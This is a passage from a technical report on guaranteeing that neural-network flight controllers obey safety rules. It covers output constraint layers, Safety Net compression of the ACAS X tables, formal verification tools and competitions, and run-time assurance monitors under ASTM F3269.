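The method also needs a fixed lower and upper bound for each input, so every region must be a box. A rule that applies when an intruder is less than 20 seconds away has a sloping boundary, because the distance covered in 20 seconds depends on the closing speed. The engineer would have to approximate that region with boxes. Flinkow and colleagues write that loss-based methods provide "(almost) no formal guarantees", and they present their framework as preparation for a proof.

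### An output layer that corrects each command

A constraint layer can rule out a forbidden command altogether. It comes last in the network, takes the proposed command $u$ and returns the nearest command in the permitted set $K$:

$$P(u) = \arg\min_{v \in K} \|v - u\|^2.$$

For the drone at 110 m, the permitted set is every climb speed up to 5 m/s. A proposed climb speed of 8 m/s is reduced to 5 m/s, while a proposed 3 m/s is unchanged.

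For simple limits the layer needs only a short formula. A layer called HardNet handles limits of the form $b_l \le A u \le b_u$ with

$$P(u) = u + A^{+}\big[\max(0,\ b_l - Au) - \max(0,\ Au - b_u)\big],$$

where $A^{+}$, the pseudoinverse of $A$, converts a correction to $Au$ into a correction to the command. For the drone, $A$ is 1 and the upper limit is 5, so the result is $8 - \max(0, 8-5) = 5$. As *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) explains, the output respects the limits for every input and every setting of the weights, provided that $A$ has full row rank. This means that no row of $A$ is a combination of the others. A drone with three velocity commands can therefore have at most three such rows. If four obstacles each impose their own limit, the layer has to solve a small optimization problem instead.

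The same idea works when the network chooses from a list. The mission-planning system ranks 8,640 courses of action, and its layer sets the probability of every uncertified one to zero. An engineer could likewise remove left turns from a network's options when two aircraft meet head-on. However, the layer's designers had to work out separately which options belong in the certified set.

Findeisen, Hirt and Nguyen (2026), in *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, trained a drone controller with a safety layer to fly through narrow simulated mazes using laser range measurements. The layer approaches the nearest permitted command in a fixed number of steps, and every intermediate command is also permitted. With the layer, the drone never touched a wall at any stage they tested, including before training. Every flight before training without the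 layer hit a wall. The network and layer together need about 36 KiB of storage on a small microcontroller.

Before training, the network had random weights and had learned nothing about walls, so the layer alone must have kept the drone away from them. Training was needed to make the flights useful. The layer also need not make the network much less flexible. According to *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025), a network with a HardNet layer keeps its universal approximation property, which means that, in principle, a large enough network can come as close as desired to any continuous behaviour that obeys the limits.

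### What changes when training passes through the layer

A safety filter outside the network can do exactly the same arithmetic, and the drone would climb at 5 m/s in either case. The difference arises in training. With an outside filter, the training program treats the correction as part of the drone's surroundings. With a layer inside the network, it can calculate how a change in the weights alters the corrected command:

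$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial P}{\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial \theta}.$$

This should give the network more direct information about the rule, but it can also stop the network learning from commands that break the rule. Commands of 6, 8 and 12 m/s all become 5 m/s, so a small change to any of them has no effect and $\partial P/\partial u$ is zero. Suppose the best climb speed at 110 m is 2 m/s. If the network proposes 8 m/s, the training program calculates that a climb slower than 5 m/s would earn more reward, but it then multiplies that result by zero, so the weights don't change.

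Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this problem action aliasing. When a command has several components, training loses only the information perpendicular to the boundary of the permitted set. The usual remedy is an extra loss term that grows with the size of the correction, such as $w(u - P(u))^2$. A proposal of 8 m/s then adds $9w$ to the loss, which pushes the network back towards 5 m/s. Once its proposals fall below 5 m/s, ordinary training can guide it to 2 m/s.

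Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing did more harm with the layer inside the network than with a filter outside it. With suitable remedies, the inside version matched or beat the outside one across a range of tasks. They also proved that the best achievable performance is the same for both. For one family of algorithms, even the weight updates are identical at every step. The choice between an embedded layer and an outside filter can therefore matter less than the debate suggests, at least when both do the same calculation.

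### Finding the permitted set

The layer's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its permitted set. One line of algebra is enough to define this set for the drone's ceiling, but calculating the safe set directly is usually impractical for a quadrotor with ten state variables. Yun and colleagues describe a method that avoids the direct calculation by using a second learned policy as a backup.

The method begins with a small region around a steady state, such as a hover, in which a simple controller provably keeps the aircraft safe. Reinforcement learning then trains a backup policy to reach that region quickly without breaking a limit on the way. During flight, the software repeatedly simulates the backup policy from the aircraft's current state to work out which commands would still let it reach the region safely. It then picks the permitted command nearest to the main policy's proposal. Nobody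 has to certify the backup network in advance, because the simulation shows whether it would succeed from the current state. A better backup policy gives the main policy more permitted commands to choose from.

Yun and colleagues report that their method was 100 per cent safe in a simulated lane-keeping task and on a ten-variable quadrotor model flying vertical loops. It also outperformed every alternative they tested. The proof assumes that the software has an exact model of how the aircraft moves and that the flight starts from a state in which the backup would succeed. A gust of wind missing from the model could break the guarantee. The software checks the simulated escape only at a finite number of moments, so the proof also needs conditions on how fast the aircraft's state can change between checks.

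This design weakens the claim that an embedded rule needs no second system. The layer depends on a backup policy, a simple stabilizing controller and a simulation that runs throughout the flight. These parts are nominally within the controller, but engineers still have to build and test them.

A strict layer can also block a maneuver the drone needs. If it never lets the drone exceed 120 m, it will hold the drone down even when climbing to 127 m is the only way to avoid another aircraft. The engineer has to include such exceptions when defining the permitted set, because the trained network cannot override the layer.

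### Safety Nets: storing every mistake

A network for ACAS X can be made correct in a different way, because the system's advice table already contains an answer for every grid point. The network can compress most of that table, and a second, smaller table can store the answers the network gets wrong. In June 2026, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center published open-source versions of this design, called Safety Nets, for HCAS and VCAS.

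Building a Safety Net starts with training each network on every point in its part of the grid. The network learns which advice scores highest, not the scores themselves. Overfitting, where a network memorizes its examples instead of learning a general pattern, is harmless here because memorizing the table is the goal. A program then runs every grid point through the trained network, compares each answer with the original table, and stores the table's advice wherever the two differ. In flight, the software rounds the measured situation to the nearest grid point and checks whether that point has a stored correction. If it does, the software returns the stored advice. Otherwise it runs the network.

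| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 32 × 41 × 41 = 53,792 | 65 × 39 × 39 × 41 = 4,053,465 |
| Advice the networks reproduce | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The HCAS grid has about 2.2 million points, compared with 21.8 million states in Julian and Kochenderfer's original table. The networks get roughly 7,500 of the HCAS points wrong. The VCAS grid has about 36.5 million points, and the networks get more than 800,000 of them wrong, so corrections take up over 99 per cent of VCAS's memory.

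A poor network makes a Safety Net larger but not less correct, because the store corrects every error the network makes. Christensen and colleagues therefore chose the network design to save memory. Networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units worked best. Training on one workstation took 77 hours for HCAS and 269 hours for VCAS. On the same machine, the finished systems answered in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, while ACAS X needs an answer only once a second.

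### How much memory a Safety Net saves

Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB that a table-based ACAS X would need. By that measure, HCAS is almost 1,000 times smaller and VCAS about 18 times smaller. However, the 4 GiB is for the full ACAS X, and HCAS and VCAS are much simpler. The original VCAS table takes 1.22 GB, so a fairer figure for VCAS is a reduction of five or six times.

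Even this comparison is too favourable to the Safety Net. The VCAS table is large because it stores a score for each of nine manoeuvres, and a Safety Net discards those scores. A list of only the best advice at each grid point, in a fixed order with one byte per entry, would take about 35 MiB for VCAS and 2 MiB for HCAS. It would give the same answers as the Safety Net, using less memory and no neural network.

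Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact file format would shrink the VCAS Safety Net to about 20 MiB, making it smaller than the one-byte list. In the same format, the HCAS Safety Net would take about 3.3 MiB, which is still larger than its list.

The approach might be more useful for the full ACAS Xu, whose grid would have about 1.2 billion points per network. If the networks still got 0.35 per cent of these wrong, each would need 4.2 million corrections. At 13 bytes each, the corrections for forty such networks would take up about 2.2 GB, over four times the memory of the flight computer that Christensen and colleagues cite. This rough projection suggests that the networks would have to be considerably more accurate than they are now.

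### Between the grid points

Christensen and colleagues describe their Safety Nets as 100 per cent correct across the discretized operational design domain, which means at the grid points, but real aircraft are almost always between them. HCAS has a grid point every 9 degrees of bearing, so rounding can shift the intruder's direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At 9,000 ft, a shift of 4.5 degrees moves the intruder about 700 ft sideways, more than the 500 ft that defines a near mid-air collision. Rounding also affects distance and time, and at long range the grid points are 8,000 ft apart.

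The original tables instead interpolate, blending the scores at the surrounding grid points. Suppose "left", "straight on" and "right" score 10, 8 and 0 at one grid point and 0, 8 and 10 at the next. Halfway between, the blended scores are 5, 8 and 5, so the best advice is "straight on". Rounding to either grid point would give "left" or "right". Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, point out that interpolation can produce advice that is not the best at any surrounding grid point. A Safety Net no longer has the scores, so it cannot reproduce this or average scores over several possible positions of the intruder, as ACAS X does to allow for imprecise sensors.

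An earlier Safety Net, described in 2021 in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, came closer to covering the gaps between grid points. It divided this space into boxes, and a proof tool checked whether every answer the network could give inside each box was consistent with the table. If the tool could not confirm this, the software used the table for the whole box. The guarantee therefore applied to continuous regions as well as single points, but when the corners of a box had different advice, advice matching any corner counted as correct.

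That guarantee required large networks and covered a narrow range of conditions. The 2021 version covered 304,000 boxes, with both aircraft at fixed speeds and no vertical separation. Its networks took up between 122 and 218 MB, compared with less than 0.2 MB for the stored table entries. The 2026 version covers all the time steps in its grid and every previous advisory, but HCAS still fixes both aircraft at 200 ft per second (about 118 knots), so the guarantee does not cover an intruder at 170 knots. Christensen and colleagues leave the extension from points to intervals for future work.

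### When the table is wrong

At the grid points, the Safety Net is "correct" if it agrees with the table, but the table can be wrong. Jeannin and colleagues examined a development version of the ACAS X table for airliners. They proved conditions under which following the advice would prevent a near mid-air collision, then checked the table's advice at 648.6 billion grid points against those conditions. Assuming that the pilot reacts after three seconds, they found that 2.3 per cent of the points had potentially unsafe advice even though a safer alternative was available.

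In one case, an aircraft was climbing through the intruder's altitude and would have passed safely. The table's advisory was not to climb, so the aircraft levelled off on a collision course, and the near miss came about 20 seconds later. The cause was largely a poor estimate of when the two aircraft would meet horizontally, which the developers began working to improve.

The 2.3 per cent figure probably overstates the danger. The test assumed the aircraft would follow the first advice indefinitely, whereas ACAS X can change its advice every second and would often correct itself. The result also predates the approved version of the system. But a Safety Net built from that table would have repeated all 15 billion questionable answers and still scored 100 per cent.

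The calculation that fills an ACAS X table penalizes collisions, alerts and reversals, but it does not favour the turn to the right that 14 CFR 91.113 requires when two aircraft meet head-on. If the table advises a left turn in that situation, the Safety Net will too. To embed the legal rule, engineers would have to change the table before they trained the networks.

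## The case for proving that the built-in rules hold

Training can make violations rare, as it did for the gliding drone, but it cannot show that none are left. Verification can show this before the aircraft flies, because a proof covers every input in its stated range.

Dense testing can miss commands that a proof method finds. In *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) studied a small network that drives a simulated car up a hill, a standard control problem. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 341,523 cells and looked for every command the network could give in each cell. Sampling 100 random points per cell found 344,126 combinations of cell and command. ReluVal, a program that proves limits on a network's outputs, found one more in less than half the time. Missing one command matters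 little for a simulated car, but in a collision-avoidance system the missed command could be a turn towards the other aircraft.

### Model checking against the Rules of the Air

Proofs are easiest when the controller follows explicit rules written by a person. In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a study led from the University of Liverpool, Webster, Fisher and colleagues wrote a rule-based decision-making program for an uncrewed aircraft and checked it against three of the UK's Rules of the Air: turn right when another aircraft approaches head-on, make all turns to the left near an aerodrome unless told otherwise, and do not taxi without permission.

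They used model checking, in which a program works through every state the system can reach and tests a formula in each one. The head-on rule became

$$\Box(\text{object approaching} \rightarrow \text{direction} = \text{right}).$$

An exhaustive check was possible because the model had a finite number of states. It contained no distances or speeds, and it represented the other aircraft only as a sensor alert that was on or off. The first version of the program satisfied all three rules, and each check took milliseconds. A more elaborate version, with 44 plans that act on stored facts about the situation, also satisfied them, but its checks took minutes or hours.

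Webster and colleagues removed the priority of collision avoidance over navigation to see whether the method would catch an ordinary programming mistake. The model checker found the fault, which would have made the aircraft start to turn right and then immediately turn left again to follow its route.

The head-on rule was too simple. If the other aircraft has already begun to roll to its left, a right turn makes a collision more likely. So the team added plans for turning left in that case and changed the formula to match. The new proof was valid, but it established only that the program follows the engineers' reading of the rule. A regulator would still have to accept that reading.

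In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues extended the list to 23 properties, many of them from interviews with experts on good airmanship. This time the checker found a real bug. The program was supposed to delete each fuel reading after using it, but one reading stayed in memory. The program could therefore have held two different fuel levels at once and approved a route for which the aircraft had too little fuel. Simulated flights had not revealed the bug because the aircraft always started with plenty of fuel. The checker took less than six minutes to find the bug, but almost two hours to prove that the corrected program was free of it.

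Some of the translations were weak, though. Three duties, including the duty to take "all possible measures" against a collision, became the same formula: if the program detects an intruder, it eventually switches to emergency avoidance. This sets no deadline, so a program that switched too late would still satisfy it. The formula also leaves the right turn to a route planner, which the proof assumes will work.

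Checking one rule, a minimum separation of 500 ft, required real distances. The team modelled a single head-on encounter and varied the sensor's range from 16,700 to 20,000 ft in steps of one metre. The separation never fell below 500 ft. With the longest range, the model's closest approach was 1,129 ft, but a detailed flight simulator gave 820 ft for the same encounter, partly because the model let the aircraft change heading instantly. Adding a realistic turn rate reduced the model's figure to 929 ft, still 109 ft more than the simulator's. The error was harmless here because both figures were well above 500 ft. If the rule had required 900 ft, the model would have proved compliance while the simulator showed a violation.

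### A two-unit network worked by hand

A neural network has no list of plans to work through, and its inputs are continuous, so a program can't test them one by one. However, a ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and a program can reason about a whole piece at once. Consider a tiny network that sets the drone's climb speed just below its ceiling:

$$v = \mathrm{ReLU}(h) - \mathrm{ReLU}(h-1), \qquad 0 \le h \le 2.$$

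Here $h$ is the drone's margin below the ceiling in metres, $v$ is the commanded climb speed in metres per second, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The proof must show that $v$ is at most 1.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, passes the whole input range through the network. The first unit outputs a value between 0 and 2. The second unit's input is between −1 and 1, so its output is between 0 and 1. The network's output $v$ is the first value minus the second, so it is at most $2 - 0 = 2$. This bound is correct, but it doesn't settle whether $v$ ever exceeds 1.

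The bound is loose because it combines values that never occur together. The first unit reaches 2 only when $h = 2$, but the second is at zero only when $h$ is 1 or less. Splitting the range at $h = 1$ solves the problem, because the second unit is off below that point and on above it:

- For $0 \le h \le 1$, $v = h - 0 = h$, which is at most 1.
- For $1 \le h \le 2$, $v = h - (h-1) = 1$.

The property therefore holds for the whole range. Splitting the range works because the network is a single linear formula in each half, so the two $h$ terms in the upper half cancel. Interval bounds alone would still give 2 in that half.

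Sometimes a better bound makes the split unnecessary. $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is never less than $\alpha x$ for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0$, this gives $v \le h$, which again allows $v = 2$. With $\alpha = 1$, it gives $v \le h - (h-1) = 1$ for the whole range. A method called α-CROWN automatically adjusts these slopes to find a tight bound.

In larger networks, good bounds alone are rarely enough to decide whether a rule holds, so the problem must also be split into cases. Each unit that could be either on or off within the input range can double the number of cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units, so the worst case is $2^{300}$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. In practice, a narrow input range fixes many units as on or off, and a good bound can eliminate large groups of cases at once.

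### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

Reluplex, published by Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues in 2017, made such proofs feasible for ACAS Xu. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear inequalities, to networks with ReLUs. The program starts without enforcing the ReLUs, repairs any unit whose output doesn't match its input under the ReLU rule, and splits a unit into its two cases only when repairs keep failing. To prove a property, an engineer enters its negation, and the program searches for an input that satisfies it. If no such input exists, the property holds; otherwise, the program returns one as a counterexample.

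The Reluplex team wrote ten properties for ACAS Xu. One is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when a nearby intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Newer tools are much faster than Reluplex. On the hill-climbing car, ReluVal took 73 seconds to do what took Reluplex almost 16 hours.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* includes 186 ACAS Xu tasks, with time limits averaging just under two minutes. Verifying them is now routine enough that MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* presents the process as a worked example for users of the company's 2026 software. The example uses α,β-CROWN, which also won the 2026 competition. This tool combines adjustable slopes with case splitting and runs on graphics processors. Second place went to vibecheck, which researchers at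 Stony Brook University built in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code.

Other tasks in the competition show what the organisers consider challenging but worth attempting:

| Task | Weights and biases | Inputs | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Advice is suitable for the encounter |
| Quadrotor in two dimensions | 275 | 6 | Controller is stable within a given region |
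| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Label stays the same under slight changes to every pixel |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Label stays the same when one or more pixels change |

A tool scores only if it solves a task within the time limit, so these figures don't all represent solved tasks. They also show that the number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. The image tasks concern small changes to a single picture, whereas a flight rule has to hold across a wide range of speeds, distances and angles. The quadrotor task is tiny by comparison, yet its designers still had to replace the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network so that the tools could handle it.

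The competition has also made it easier to state flight rules. The new version of its file format, VNN-LIB 2.0, can express linear relations between inputs and comparisons between two runs of the same network, which the older version could not. An engineer could now write "less than 20 seconds away" as a relation between distance and closing speed instead of approximating the region with boxes.

Verification programs can have bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and it includes a set of tasks designed to expose unsound tools. A subtler problem is that many proofs assume exact arithmetic, while flight computers and verification programs round their results. In the hill-climbing test, Reluplex reported three commands that occur only just outside the cells it was checking. An engineer can guard against rounding errors by proving a slightly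 stricter limit than the rule requires.

### One command and a whole flight

The tiny network's climb speed is always at most 1 m/s, but this doesn't show that the drone stays below its ceiling. That also depends on how often the network issues a new command. Suppose the drone immediately adopts each commanded speed and holds it for $T$ seconds. Its next margin is then

$$h_{\text{next}} = h - T v.$$

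A drone with 0.6 m to spare climbs at 0.6 m/s, so if commands update every half second, it has 0.3 m left at the next update. More generally, any margin between 0 and 2 m becomes one between 0 and 1.5 m. Since the new margin is still between 0 and 2 m, the same argument applies to the next step, and the proof covers a flight of any length.

If commands update every two seconds, the same drone climbs 1.2 m and ends up 0.6 m above the ceiling. It stays there because the network commands a climb speed of zero whenever $h$ is negative. The network and the proof that $v \le 1$ are the same in both cases.

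Researchers call a property open-loop if it concerns a single output, and closed-loop if it concerns the controller and aircraft together. The ten ACAS Xu properties are open-loop, as is a Safety Net's agreement with its table. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) points out that most work on ACAS Xu has been open-loop, although the system's purpose is to prevent collisions.

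### Following an encounter to its end

Julian and Kochenderfer's reachability method provides a closed-loop proof. A verification tool first finds every command the network could give in each small cell of states. A second program then calculates where those commands could take the aircraft, marks every cell it might enter, and repeats this for the next time step. The marked region includes every state the aircraft could reach, and may include some it could not. If the region never includes a collision state, the system is safe under the model's assumptions.

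Julian and Kochenderfer applied the method to an early version of VerticalCAS, which had nine networks, each with five layers of 20 units. With 3.65 million cells and nine possible advisories, they needed 32.8 million Reluplex queries, which took 175 hours of processor time. They proved that no near mid-air collision would occur in any encounter that began 40 seconds before the aircraft lost horizontal separation. They assumed that the intruder flew level and that the pilot responded immediately and accelerated within set limits.

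The guarantee depends heavily on these assumptions. Letting the pilot accelerate at up to half the strength of gravity, instead of a third, broke it. So did allowing a reaction delay of up to three seconds. For example, the system may tell a pilot just below the intruder to descend, but the pilot keeps climbing for three seconds and ends up above it. The system then reverses its advice to a climb, just as the pilot begins to follow the instruction to descend. This can repeat until the aircraft meet. A penalty that prevents the system from reversing its advice more than once restored the guarantee.

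A failed proof doesn't always mean the controller is unsafe, because the marked region is larger than the true one. In the hill-climbing example, the method guaranteed success only for disturbances up to 0.25, while worst-case simulations suggested the car would succeed at almost twice that level. Smaller cells would narrow the gap but require more computation.

In 2022, Bak and Tran found that the neural-network compression of an early ACAS Xu prototype was unsafe. Their method rounds the aircraft's state to a grid and works backwards from collisions to the states that could lead to them. In one encounter they tabulate, the distance between the two aircraft falls from about 4,200 to 1,800 ft in eleven seconds while the networks advise a weak and then a strong right turn.

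A year later, in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues (2023) proved that the aircraft stayed safe in every scenario they chose. They studied the five ACAS Xu networks that handle encounters at the same altitude, including the switching between them, and allowed for some uncertainty about the starting positions. The two results are consistent because the 2023 proof covers only selected starting regions, and a single collision outside them is enough to make the system unsafe.

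### Boeing's network at the minimum distance

Liu, Cofer and Osipychev (2023), in *Verifying an Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Marabou*, used Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, on one of the smaller networks from Boeing's Caravan project. The network has two hidden layers of 64 units, controls only the turn rate, and should keep the aircraft at least 2,000 m from an intruder.

Proving this for a whole flight was too difficult, so they examined the moment when the aircraft are exactly 2,000 m apart. Suppose both fly at the same speed and the intruder is somewhere to the right. If $\psi$ is the intruder's heading minus the Caravan's, and $\omega$ is how far the Caravan turns right in the next second, both in degrees, the distance shrinks when

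$$\omega > \psi.$$

The Caravan can turn by at most 3 degrees in a second, so the network's output matters only when the two headings differ by less than that. For every intruder direction they sampled, Liu and colleagues found cases where the network could have stopped the distance between the aircraft from shrinking but didn't. They believe it failed because training rarely reached these situations.

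The aircraft would only close by about 7 m at most in that second, because their headings are nearly parallel and their speeds are no more than 70 m/s. But the distance is already at its minimum, and the check does not show that the network will correct itself later.

Liu and colleagues also tested six typical encounters and found unexpected behaviour in five. Cofer describes a successful result in which the Caravan always turns away when both aircraft fly in the same direction less than 2,750 m apart. That test assumed the Caravan was on its planned route, which may explain why it passed despite the failures at 2,000 m. The head-on test required only a turn in either direction, so passing it would not have shown compliance with 14 CFR 91.113. In a separate sensitivity test, changing the inputs by 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1 could turn a strong left command into a right one.

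The Marabou tool accepts only linear relations, but one of the network's inputs depends on the sine of another. Liu and colleagues therefore fixed the angle to the goal in each analysis, so a successful proof covers only the chosen angles. The counterexamples are still useful because engineers can add them to the training data, but they would then have to verify the retrained network from the beginning.

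### The gliding drone

Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) could not prove the ideal property for the gliding drone, which is that from any starting state, it eventually reaches its target line and stays close to it forever. The drone should be an easier case because its controller is tiny. The networks in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* had hidden layers of six, four and one units. But neither of the tools used could prove the property, because Marabou cannot process the drone's equations of motion, and CORA, which follows the drone through time, cannot cover a flight of unlimited length.

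They therefore tried two easier tasks. In the first, they used Marabou to check single commands. For example, if the drone is far enough above the line, the network should always make it pitch down. They could prove this for the ordinary network only when the drone was at least 46 units above the line. Special training reduced the figure to between 27 and 30. The equivalent rule for a drone below the line needed 42 units with every network. Since the horizontal positions in the training data range only from about 0.5 to 42, these guarantees cover very little. Kessler and colleagues call the resulting region "so wide as to be useless in real applications".

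A rule for drones near the line failed at every distance tested. Another, which requires a fast-diving drone just above the line to pitch up, passed at every distance, even for the ordinary network. This is suspicious, because Flinkow and colleagues found that their own ordinary network broke the same rule on every random input. The networks may have been different, or there may have been no permitted state that met all the rule's conditions, in which case the proof would succeed whatever the network did. An engineer can rule out the second possibility by checking that at least one permitted state meets all the conditions.

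The second task covered 20 seconds of flight. CORA proved that a network trained to resist small input changes would finish within two units of the line, but it could not prove this for the ordinary network. The starting height could vary by about three units, while the other five variables had to start at exact values. With a wider range of starting states, the calculated region grew until the program crashed. Even after Kessler and colleagues simplified the equations and divided the starting range into smaller parts, some runs took more than eight hours. The flight model was also two-dimensional and did not include turbulence.

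The main obstacle was the drone's aerodynamic equations, not the small network. The equations contain many nonlinear terms, and the errors in approximating them accumulate over time. Other closed-loop problems are difficult too. Kessler and colleagues report that no tool had solved the spacecraft-docking task in the most recent results from ARCH-COMP, a competition for verifying whole control systems.

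### Checking a safety certificate during operation

Most of the work in a proof for the whole range of states goes into situations the aircraft will never encounter. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) avoid this by checking only the states the vehicle could reach soon.

Their method uses a certificate, which is a function $B$ that gives each state a number. It must be at least zero in every starting state and negative in every unsafe one. Wherever $B$ is zero or more, it must also satisfy

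$$\dot{B} + \alpha(B) \ge 0,$$

where $\dot{B}$ is its rate of change and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. If all these conditions hold, the vehicle can never reach an unsafe state. The drone's margin $h$ below its ceiling is a simple example, because the barrier condition $v \le a\,h$ is this formula with $B = h$ and $\alpha(B) = aB$. For more complicated vehicles, a neural network can learn $B$, but then somebody has to verify that network.

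Henzinger and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated satellite approaching another. At each step, their program calculates every state the satellite could reach within a set time, given the limits on its thrust. If all of these are safe, the program checks nothing more at that step. If one is unsafe, it searches between the current state and the unsafe one for the boundary where $B = 0$. It then checks the linear piece of the network at that point and spreads outwards through neighbouring pieces, which differ in whether a single unit is on or off. Within each piece, the conditions are linear and quick to test.

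The table compares this with a conventional proof made before operation. The last two columns are for a lookahead of 200 steps, or 20 seconds, in a test with 323 starting states.

| Certificate network | Proof before operation | Average time per step | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 units | Valid, after 50 s | 4.1 ms | 0 |
| 4 layers of 8 units | Valid, after 253 s | 8.2 ms | 0 |
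| 8 layers of 16 units | No answer after 2 hours | 4.0–7.8 ms | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 units | Invalid, after 6 s | 4.4–8.9 ms | 181 |

The satellite receives a new command every 100 ms, so there is plenty of time for the check. The check also found faults in the eight-layer certificate, which the conventional tool could neither prove nor disprove in two hours. With a four-second lookahead, that certificate triggered warnings in just five runs. A warning means the certificate fails somewhere the satellite might go, but the satellite won't necessarily enter an unsafe state.

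The method needs an accurate model of the satellite's motion and reliable limits on its thrust, but it doesn't need access to the controller. It also loses one of the main advantages of verification, because an operator may not learn that the certificate is faulty until the vehicle is in use. The vehicle then needs a fail-safe that can take over, and Henzinger and colleagues warn that the fail-safe may not act in time if the vehicle is already close to the edge of its safe region.

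## The case for an outside monitor that can take over

The satellite in Henzinger and colleagues' tests needs a fail-safe in case its certificate is faulty. Run-time assurance (RTA) uses a fail-safe as the main protection. If a small, trusted system can always stop the network before it does harm, the network can be as large and opaque as its designers like.

The main argument for an outside monitor, given by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, is that its safety proof doesn't depend on how the network works. The proof gets no harder as the network grows, and engineers don't have to repeat it when they retrain the network. It is also simpler because the monitor only has to keep the aircraft safe, while the network also has to find a good route and complete the mission.

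The argument depends on the trusted system being simpler than the network. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, asks whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned part. They clearly can for a height ceiling, but it is much harder when the network interprets camera images.

### From Simplex to ASTM F3269-21

Seto and colleagues proposed the Simplex architecture in 1998 as a safe way to upgrade control software while a system is running. If the new controller malfunctions, an older, simpler one takes over. According to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues in *ASTM F3269*, Lui Sha applied the idea to aerospace in the 2001 paper "Using simplicity to control complexity". Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) were calling it run-time assurance by 2013. A 2015 study extended it to several layers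 of an aircraft's software, from the control surfaces up to mission planning for a fleet.

NASA developed a similar design from a system to stop fighters from flying into the ground. Work on that system began in the mid-1980s, Hook and Skoog write in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*. NASA later adapted it to other aircraft, including small drones, and added monitors for closed airspace and forced landings. The FAA took an interest, and the standards body ASTM International formed a working group to turn the idea into a standard, F3269, which was published in October 2017.

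The current edition, F3269-21, is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The 2017 title mentioned only unmanned aircraft, but the new edition may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft and to ground systems. Its worked examples include a machine-learning autopilot and a neural-network flight controller.

### The trusted parts

F3269 surrounds the untrusted controller with four trusted parts. On a drone with a 120 m ceiling, they would work like this:

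- The **input manager** checks sensor data before the other parts use it. For example, it could compare the altimeter with the satellite-navigation height and reject a reading that jumps 50 m in a tenth of a second.
- The **safety monitor** uses the checked data to decide whether the drone is about to exceed the ceiling.
- The **recovery controller** supplies a safe command, such as braking the climb and then hovering.
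- The **switch** passes on the network's command or the recovery controller's, as the monitor instructs.

The monitor can examine the network's commands or only the aircraft's behaviour. Examining the commands may give earlier warning, but it also exposes the monitor to untrusted data. When Nagarajan and colleagues wrote, the 2021 edition was still a draft, and the working group had not decided whether the network's output should go through the input manager first.

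The trusted parts (the monitor, the switch and the recovery controller) must be as reliable as the network would have had to be without them, which can mean the highest level of assurance. RTA therefore still requires conventional certification work, but moves it from the network to software where conventional methods are effective.

The monitor and recovery controller must also work in every condition in which the network flies. If the network can handle winds of 15 m/s but the recovery controller can hold the drone steady only up to 10 m/s, the operator must either build a better recovery controller or ground the drone when the wind exceeds 10 m/s.

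A recovery can protect people on the ground without saving the aircraft. In a German Aerospace Center project on low-altitude cargo delivery, the monitor ends the flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted area, before it can reach a populated one. This is acceptable only because the planned route crosses empty land.

Two monitors may trigger conflicting recoveries at once. For example, a ground-collision monitor may command a climb while a ceiling monitor commands a descent. F3269 requires a clear order of priority but lets the designer choose it. Hook and Skoog's design has a component called the "moral compass", which compares the consequences of each violation and acts on the most serious one. It puts human life above the aircraft and safety above the mission. Someone still has to rank the rules, as they would for a planner with a rulebook.

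### How early the monitor must act

Suppose the drone is climbing at 5 m/s towards its 120 m ceiling. This version has stronger motors than the earlier one and can brake at 4 m/s². The sensors, monitor, switch and motors take 0.3 seconds in total to respond, during which the drone climbs another 1.5 m. It then needs 3.1 m to stop. The monitor must therefore act by

$$120 - (5 \times 0.3) - \frac{5^2}{2 \times 4} \approx 115.4\ \text{m}.$$

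If the altimeter can read up to 2 m too low, the monitor has to act at an indicated height of 113.4 m.

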